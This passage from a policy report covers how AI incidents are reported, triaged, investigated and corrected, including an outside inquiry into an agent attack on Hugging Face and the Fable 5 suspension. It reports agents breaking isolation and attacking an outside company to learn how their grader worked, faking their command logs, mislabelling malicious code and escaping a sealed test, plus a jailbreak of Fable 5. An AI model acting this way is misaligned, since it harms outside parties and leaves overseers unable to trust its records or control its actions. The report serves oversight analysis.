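Employees can reveal failures that their company would rather keep quiet. In the model above, they raise p, the chance of discovery, which makes silence riskier for the company even if the fine stays the same. But they will report failures only if they expect to keep their jobs.

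In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter demanding "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Bommasani and colleagues explain that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and that protection is generally weaker in private companies than in public bodies. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create a serious risk without breaking any law. They therefore suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports.

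Lawmakers also have to decide whether to protect contractors. Covering them costs companies more, because they may need extra reporting channels. But staff at Irregular, which built Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, could have been among the first to notice the open internet connection. A law that protected only the developer's own employees would not have covered them.

SB 53, which California enacted three months after the expert report, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk might have to rely on more general laws.

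Anonymity helps, but Wei and Heim found that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also makes a report harder to investigate, since nobody can ask an unknown reporter for details. NASA's returnable strip would solve part of this problem for AI as well, because an analyst could question the employee before deleting their name. But if only four people at a company knew about a failure, their manager could probably guess who had reported it, so the employee would still need legal protection against dismissal.

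## Sorting reports and finding causes

An authority that makes it safe to report failures will soon have more reports than it can investigate. Its staff have to separate real failures from mistaken reports, decide which failures are urgent, and only then look for causes.

### Scoring severity

Institutions often start by giving each report a severity score, for instance from 1 for a trivial event to 5 for a catastrophe. The scale needs measurable thresholds, or two assessors will score the same event differently. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, assessors check whether a failure affected more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasted more than 24 hours, reached at least two member states or cost more than €100,000.

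*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents these thresholds as a middle course between two AI laws. The EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health" gives developers nothing to measure. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars are clear, but they leave out a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. The AI industry has no standard classification of its own, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so one company's scores may mean little to another.

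Severity also differs from urgency. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare break-in as "low", which fairly described the harm so far. But the hole in the portal was still open when OpenAI's email arrived, so the report needed a fast answer despite the low rating. If assessors score only the harm already done, they will deal with such reports last.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 concern serious failures. Its analysts can't study them all, so a filter (software, or junior staff with a checklist) picks out the ones that look serious. The filter catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

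serious reports flagged = 0.90 × 100 = 90

other reports flagged = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The analysts get 585 alerts, and only 90 of them, or about 15%, are serious. The filter rarely flags a harmless report, but harmless reports outnumber serious ones 99 to 1, so most alerts are false alarms. Another 10 serious reports are among the 9,415 that no analyst looks at.

If an analyst needs two hours per alert, the 585 alerts take 1,170 hours, including 990 spent on false alarms. One full-time analyst could manage that over a year, but not if the alerts arrive in bursts. If a quarter of them come in a single month, perhaps because one company's disclosure prompts others to search their records, the analyst would have nearly 300 hours of work that month, and a serious report could wait for weeks.

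The authority can make its filter stricter or more sensitive. The figures below are invented too.

| Filter | Serious reports caught | Other reports flagged | Alerts | Share that are serious | Serious reports missed | Analysts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 169 | 41% | 30 | 338 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 10 | 1,170 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 1 | 4,158 |

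Moving from the strict filter to the medium one takes about 42 more hours of work for each extra serious case found, and moving from medium to sensitive takes 332 hours, or about eight working weeks. That is a lot of time for finding a wrongly refused refund, but very little if the missed report concerns a stolen model or help with a biological weapon. So it makes sense to use a sensitive filter for a few high-stakes kinds of report and a stricter one for everything else.

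Inviting reports of near misses makes the problem worse. If near misses add 20,000 reports and no serious failures, the medium filter produces 1,585 alerts but still catches only 90 serious cases, so the share of alerts that are serious drops below 6%. Near misses are worth collecting as warnings, but they probably need their own queue and staff.

Real searches can be far more lopsided, as when Anthropic flagged 9.2 million records and confirmed only four serious incidents.

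### Deciding which failures other countries need to hear about

Some failures need a response from several governments. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for recognising them, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor reaches one of three outcomes: escalate (countries must coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer help) or discard (no international response).

| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
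|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate even without harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
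| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 ("severe") out of 5? | Escalate if criterion 6 also applies |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the event require several countries? | Escalate if the harm is severe, otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts separately towards escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert |

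An event that passes through all eight without triggering anything is also discarded.

Criterion 3 follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases there are. Criterion 4 comes from DORA, under which financial firms add up related failures. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it at this stage.

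They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. For each incident, they asked whether it would have been escalated, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries involved or the data the developer could supply, to see when the outcome would change.

Five incidents led to escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. This triggered immediate escalation, although none of the three events listed under criterion 3 obviously describes it. Two were Russian influence campaigns, one of which planted propaganda where AI developers collect training data. The other two were sexualised deepfakes, which the image generator Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and psychological harm to chatbot users.

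In the deepfake and chatbot cases, no single image or conversation was severe enough, so the assessors used criterion 4 to group them. The paper does not clearly explain why both groups then passed the severity test, even though neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. The assessors therefore seem to have escalated the cases because they judged them obviously serious.

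Two incidents led to an alert. In the first, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. In the second, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

The assessors discarded the last three. One was an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement, and another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it, so the event failed the first criterion. That is consistent, but it means a failure to pass on a warning doesn't count as an AI incident under this framework.

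The same people wrote the criteria and judged the results, and they concede that other assessors might have decided differently. All ten incidents were prominent enough for someone to document them. The exercise can therefore reveal serious cases that the criteria miss, but it provides almost no evidence of how many false alarms they would raise among thousands of ordinary reports.

The criteria work worst for ongoing harm. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a risk of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If assessors treat this as one worldwide incident, they have to escalate it every day; otherwise, they never consider it. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. An authority might act if the 0.07% rose to 0.1%. Developers would first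 have to measure the same thing continuously, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published one-off studies with different definitions. This kind of alarm would also fail to go off if the usual level were already too high.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. There seems to be no public account of which events each side should report through it, or how quickly. The events under criterion 3 would be a reasonable start, because the two governments wouldn't have to agree on how much harm had occurred. Reporting a theft of weights would be awkward, since each side might suspect the other. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as losing control. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped from a sealed test, would count under almost any definition. The Medicare break-in would call for escalation if it also counts, but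 otherwise for an alert at most, because the level of harm was low.

### What an investigator needs

To find the cause of a failure, an investigator needs several kinds of record:

- logs of what users asked and what the system did;
- the version of the model that was running, and the environment it ran in;
- the agent's task and permissions, and any changes to them;
- the organisation's decisions, such as who approved the system, which safeguards they relied on and which risks they accepted.

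Sidhu and colleagues stress organisational records as well as technical ones. A log can show that Anthropic's models reached the internet during a test, but not why the testers believed that was impossible. Under the American agencies' October practices, developers should also preserve model weights and training environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA.

Logs can be useless in an investigation if they arrive late, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes advice for American federal agencies on this problem. The federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

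This baseline would have been barely long enough for some of the incidents of 2026. Anthropic discovered its January break-in after six to eight months, when logs kept to this standard might already have left searchable storage. If the 19 visa applications date from August 2025, as one account says, they were discovered after about 13 months, and the logs could have been gone. The baseline doesn't bind AI developers, who evidently kept their records for long enough. But keeping more logs also means keeping more of what users typed, which is a real loss of privacy.

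### Why failures are hard to reproduce

Engineers usually confirm the cause of a software fault by making it happen again. This often fails with AI because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. With an agent, a small early difference changes its next action, which changes the situation it faces at every later step. The websites it visited may also have changed, or the developer may have replaced the model.

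Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

1 − 0.99^n.

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, an investigator has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent runs, and needs 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Ten runs without the fault would be weak evidence that it is absent, though a company might be tempted to report that it "could not reproduce" the fault.

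Investigators may reproduce a failure and still not know why the system acted as it did. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that ordinary incident response doesn't adequately handle decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. If investigators can't tell how far a problem extends, an organisation may shut down much more than it needs to.

More than 400 people discussed such problems at NIST's incident workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, they found that ordinary security tools, which monitor networks, devices and accounts, may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They wanted common formats for documenting incidents, ways to trace a task across several agents, and monitoring that also records an agent's reasoning.

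Workshop participants also worried about who holds the evidence. A hospital might buy an AI system from a reseller, which gets the model from a developer and runs it on a cloud company's computers. Each of these companies may hold part of the record, and the hospital may have no right to see any of it. Participants proposed better contracts that include audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence and notify customers of incidents.

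MeriTalk quotes NIST's report on the workshop as concluding that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It may also update its guidance on logs. So far, the workshop has produced mostly a list of needs rather than tested methods.

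Injured parties have even fewer records to examine. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that an agent's vendor keeps the full record of its actions, while the organisation it affected has only the logs of its own accounts and services. The article advises affected organisations to keep those logs out of the agent's reach and to treat the agent's description of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence. Mitiga has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but the advice is sound, and the Hugging Face inquiry in August had already shown why.

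### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After the July attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then had them back twice in August when they raised questions about gaps in the data, for a total of six days. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

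METR had already set out what investigating such an incident fully would require, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had in this one |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind most of the rest |
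| Complete transcripts of the agents' runs | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. To check whether they had enough, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

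#### What they concluded

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also found that the agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was graded. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Earlier accounts said the agents were looking for the test answers, but they had already worked out how to generate those.

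The right correction depends on why the agents cheated. If they had cheated to get the answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better. But many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. The test designers estimated that this was true of 30–40% of the target programs. Removing those tasks would take away one reason to cheat, but not the agents' willingness to attack an outside company to do so.

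#### What they could not check

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The inquiry also did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, although METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a report that May.

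In about 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had faked part of the record, so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found agents testing this trick only in small, obvious ways. They think agents are unlikely to have hidden anything larger, but they can't rule it out.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive when it gave a malicious code change a harmless description. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

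OpenAI didn't pay METR, apart from giving it about $400,000 worth of free model use. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

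The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and it is more credible for being open about its weaknesses. It doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, because nobody outside the company was assigned to check that.

### How air accident investigators differ

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the FAA, which matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The crew of TWA Flight 514, for example, had misunderstood an air traffic controller. The FAA employs the controllers, so an FAA inquiry would have had to judge its own staff.

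Air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. Gomez and colleagues note that Annex 13 of the international convention on civil aviation extends this no-blame principle to near misses. The principle encourages people to admit mistakes, as NASA's reporting system does. But investigators can only recommend changes, so somebody else must have the power to order them.

Like the NTSB, METR isn't a regulator and wasn't trying to assign blame. But the NTSB can demand evidence by law, decides for itself what to examine and doesn't need the airline's consent to publish. METR depended on OpenAI for all three, and a company with more to hide could have declined to invite anyone.

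The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* reports on workshops that Harvard researchers held in 2021 about copying the NTSB for computer security. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies. The board would have no regulatory powers, so like the NTSB it would rely on others to act on its findings.

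Such a board would need many investigators. The Hugging Face inquiry took three people six days on site, or 18 working days, not counting the writing. If each of the 90 serious cases in the triage example needed as much, they would take 1,620 working days a year, enough for seven or eight full-time staff. The full investigations that METR has in mind would need several times as many staff.

An investigator who looked into near misses, as aviation investigators do, might have started work before the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, it replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. This was a normal way to clean up a compromised system, but an outside investigator would have wanted to copy the messages first and might have asked why the agents were communicating with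 one another.

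## Ordering corrections and acting in an emergency

OpenAI chose who could examine the Hugging Face attack and which fixes to make. A company may correct a failure well without outside pressure, but if it doesn't, somebody else needs the power to require it to.

The table lists the means of correction from weakest to strongest. The speeds are rough estimates, because the law seldom sets them.

| Means | Who can use it | What they must show | Speed |
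|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone | Nothing, though a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit | Hours |
| Request | Any authority or injured party | Nothing, and the company may refuse | Hours to days |
| Information order | Regulators and state attorneys general | That the information is relevant to their legal task | Weeks |
| Required change | Regulators | A breach of the law, or a risk the law covers | Months |
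| Restriction or recall | Regulators, and the US Commerce Department for exports | A serious risk, a safety defect or a national security reason | Usually months, but hours for an export order |
| Fine | Regulators in the EU, mostly courts in the US | A breach, often an intentional or negligent one | Months to years |
| Court order | A judge, if a regulator or injured party asks | A strong case for a temporary order, full proof for a permanent one | Days if temporary, otherwise years |
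| Criminal law | Prosecutors | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent | Years |

Stronger measures mostly take longer because they require more proof. Export orders and temporary court orders are exceptions, since officials can use them before anyone has established all the facts.

Criminal law is poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, told ITWeb that the only workable guardrails have serious consequences "like jail time". But laws against computer intrusion generally apply only when someone meant to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic did. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a manager who hid an incident from investigators.

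### The European Commission's powers over models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. National authorities handle most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission can go through four steps:

1. It requests documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers.
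2. It evaluates the model itself under Article 92, if the answers are insufficient or it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.
3. It requires corrective measures under Article 93. It can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
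4. It fines the provider, up to the Act's limit of €15 million or 3% of turnover. It must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or failed to cooperate with an earlier step.

Before demanding access or corrective measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding. Most cases will probably end this way, because both sides avoid a court case.

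By early December the Commission had publicly used only the first power. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the known recipients had to answer questions about copyright rather than safety.

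The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But for models, the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with one, so these requests were probably mandatory.

The Commission's public statements have gone further than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it will have to rely heavily on the companies or on outside experts.

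There are two important gaps. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a recall can remove only released models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a recall from the European market would not have stopped them.

### American investigations under general law

The US has no federal equivalent of these powers, so officials rely on laws that apply to any business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by the end of September 2026, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters.

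The FTC can demand documents, but to order a change it must show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. These standards suit a case where a company misled its customers about safety. They fit less well when an agent attacks another organisation, because the victim wasn't a customer. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company pays penalties if it breaks it.

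State attorneys general can act separately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. He argues that developers have a legal responsibility not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. California's unfair competition law lets him treat a breach of another law as an unfair business practice, and a court can then order the company to stop. Bonta has also joined more than 20 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large models, which suggests they consider existing laws insufficient.

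### Waymo and the school buses

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has much more experience with recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis began passing stopped school buses, and the records show what each step of the correction achieved.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what others on the road will do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way, and it drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. This explanation and most of the 2025 dates below come from Waymo's own filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

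| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which it deploys widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car drives past a bus in the first case that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to make an urgent software change |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about a school district's request to stop driving at school times |
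| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 3 December | NHTSA sends a formal request for information |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car illegally passes another bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the software change worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

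Waymo's monitoring detected the first case, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of press coverage, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists the reason as "Media Reports". Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates the reported incident, in Atlanta, to 22 September as well, so it may have been the case Waymo detected.

Waymo updated the last car 56 days after the first known case. NHTSA had opened its investigation 13 days before Waymo decided on the change, but Waymo says its engineers found the fault while studying a rise in such events. The dates can't establish whether the investigation made the engineers work faster.

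Waymo filed the recall 23 days after the last car had received the update, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It did put on public record the defect and the date by which Waymo said it had fixed it. NHTSA could then count incidents after that date.

#### Whether the violations continued

By late November 2025, when NHTSA wrote to Waymo, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, a figure cited in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that in one of them, a car went by while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district about software updates on 5 November, though Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by 23 January and said they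 had continued after the recall. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school.

The violation on 12 January, by contrast, resulted from a human mistake that the November update could not have prevented. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

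In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update, but the period after the update was also much longer. The update ended 56 days after the first known case, and the new inquiry came 354 days later. If the cars met the same number of buses each day and NHTSA counted throughout, the update could have cut the daily rate of violations by up to 84% and most violations would still have come afterwards (56/354 is about 16%). If the count stopped earlier, the possible reduction is smaller. NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

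Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations. Waymo probably removed one cause of the violations while at least one other remained, and nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can say how much safer the cars became.

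### Recalling software

Waymo could update 3,067 cars in 12 days because it owned all of them and didn't need to track down customers. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can similarly replace the model, restore an older version or switch it off for every user at once. This works, but it disrupts businesses that have built the model into their products.

A recall fails when people can download a model's weights. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Users may already have removed the safeguards, retrained the model or published it under another name. If 10,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 95% deleted it on request, an attacker could still use any one of the 500 remaining copies.

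The EU's extra duties for the most capable models apply even if a developer releases the weights under an open licence. The Commission could therefore order a recall that the developer cannot complete. The Commission could still press hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. This would help most with very large models, which few people can run at home. But the developer's best chance to correct a dangerous open model is before releasing it.

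### Company pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because tests indicated that it might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the same month the company also halted part of the model's training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run, which resumed on 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests after its models' break-ins and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August account. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

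No regulator ordered any of these pauses. They were probably faster than an official order would have been, because a company can stop its own computers on suspicion alone. They also covered training and testing, which a product recall would miss.

But the company also decides what to pause and when the problem is solved. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which no outsider can measure. Even an honest company may become confident too early under commercial pressure. Such pauses would be easier to trust if the company published the tests it had to pass before restarting and let someone else check the results.

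### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government caused the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though from the outside it looked like another company pause. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the model's release, Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

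Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after the order, and general access returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce that demonstration. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic's claim rests on its own testing, and the government has not published evidence for its view.

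Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. Officials could have used such a scale on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added capability.

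#### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

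The legal difficulty is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because users see the answer but not the weights or source code. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on many answers (distillation). But the export rules for software don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct some of its source code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country.

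The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the legal question, and officials could use the same method again.

### Preparing for an emergency

The Fable 5 case shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off within seven hours. The developer can switch one off faster, and a cloud company can cut off the models it hosts. CISA can issue emergency directives, but these bind only federal civilian agencies. The EU's AI Act doesn't appear to give the Commission a separate emergency procedure for general-purpose models.

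Legal power is of little use if staff don't know who may give the order. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries discussed this at the Athens Roundtable conference in London in December 2025. The resulting report, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, concludes that the capacity to respond often exists "on paper only". Organisations have plans that nobody has tested. Staff may have forgotten their training, or advances in AI may have made it obsolete.

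The report recommends several measures, though not every participant endorsed them:

- emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them, named leaders and sufficient resources;
- regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an invented emergency;
- "circuit breakers", which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash.

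Emergency exercises are mandatory in aviation and nuclear power, but for AI they have been rare and fairly narrow. CISA ran two with companies in 2024, mainly to practise sharing information about attacks on AI systems and coordinating a response. Neither tested whether a government could suspend a widely used model. An exercise that tested this might have revealed before June 2026 that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

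In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents and for "advance authorization", according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Presumably this means deciding beforehand who may isolate a system, so that nobody has to find a senior official during an intrusion.

#### The case against broad powers

Critics of the Fable 5 order have good reasons to fear a general power to switch models off. The government gave Anthropic no detailed explanation, and outsiders couldn't tell whether other companies faced the same risk. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Anthropic warns in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would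 essentially halt new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

Some participants at the Athens Roundtable objected more broadly to requirements to act before harm occurs. They thought these could be speculative, burdensome and hard to defend politically. Others replied that some harms spread too quickly, or do too much permanent damage, for governments to wait for proof.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a narrower power shortly before the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal to let the government block a model after an outside assessment, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International points out that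 the order partly fits this proposal, since it concerned cybersecurity and followed a finding by outside researchers. But the order lacked the protections Amodei wanted, which matter most when officials act in secret.

A simple calculation shows why an emergency power should also expire. Let p be the probability that a suspension would prevent serious misuse, H the daily harm from that misuse and C the daily cost of the suspension. Suspending the model makes sense only while

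pH > C.

If p is 5%, a suspension is reasonable only if the harm is more than 20 times the cost. If tests then show that weaker models can do the same thing, p might fall to 0.5%, and the harm would have to be more than 200 times the cost. A suspension that was reasonable when it was ordered can therefore become unreasonable within days.

A law could let officials suspend a model for, say, 72 hours on limited evidence if they gave the company written reasons. To extend the suspension, they would have to convince a judge, with advice from technical experts who had tested the model. A mistaken suspension would then last three days instead of 18. The law would also need to set a threshold for the first 72 hours, or officials could issue one short order after another. For slower harms, such as a biased recruitment filter, officials could use ordinary corrective powers instead.

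## How existing oversight bodies are built

To suspend a model for 72 hours, officials need legal authority to order it, access to the model and staff who can test it. Outside China, only the European Commission comes close to having all three. The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but can't order developers to act. California's Office of Emergency Services is legally entitled to incident reports but can't make a developer change its model.

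The table shows ten bodies as they stood in early December 2026. One of them, Australia's regulator, is still only a plan.

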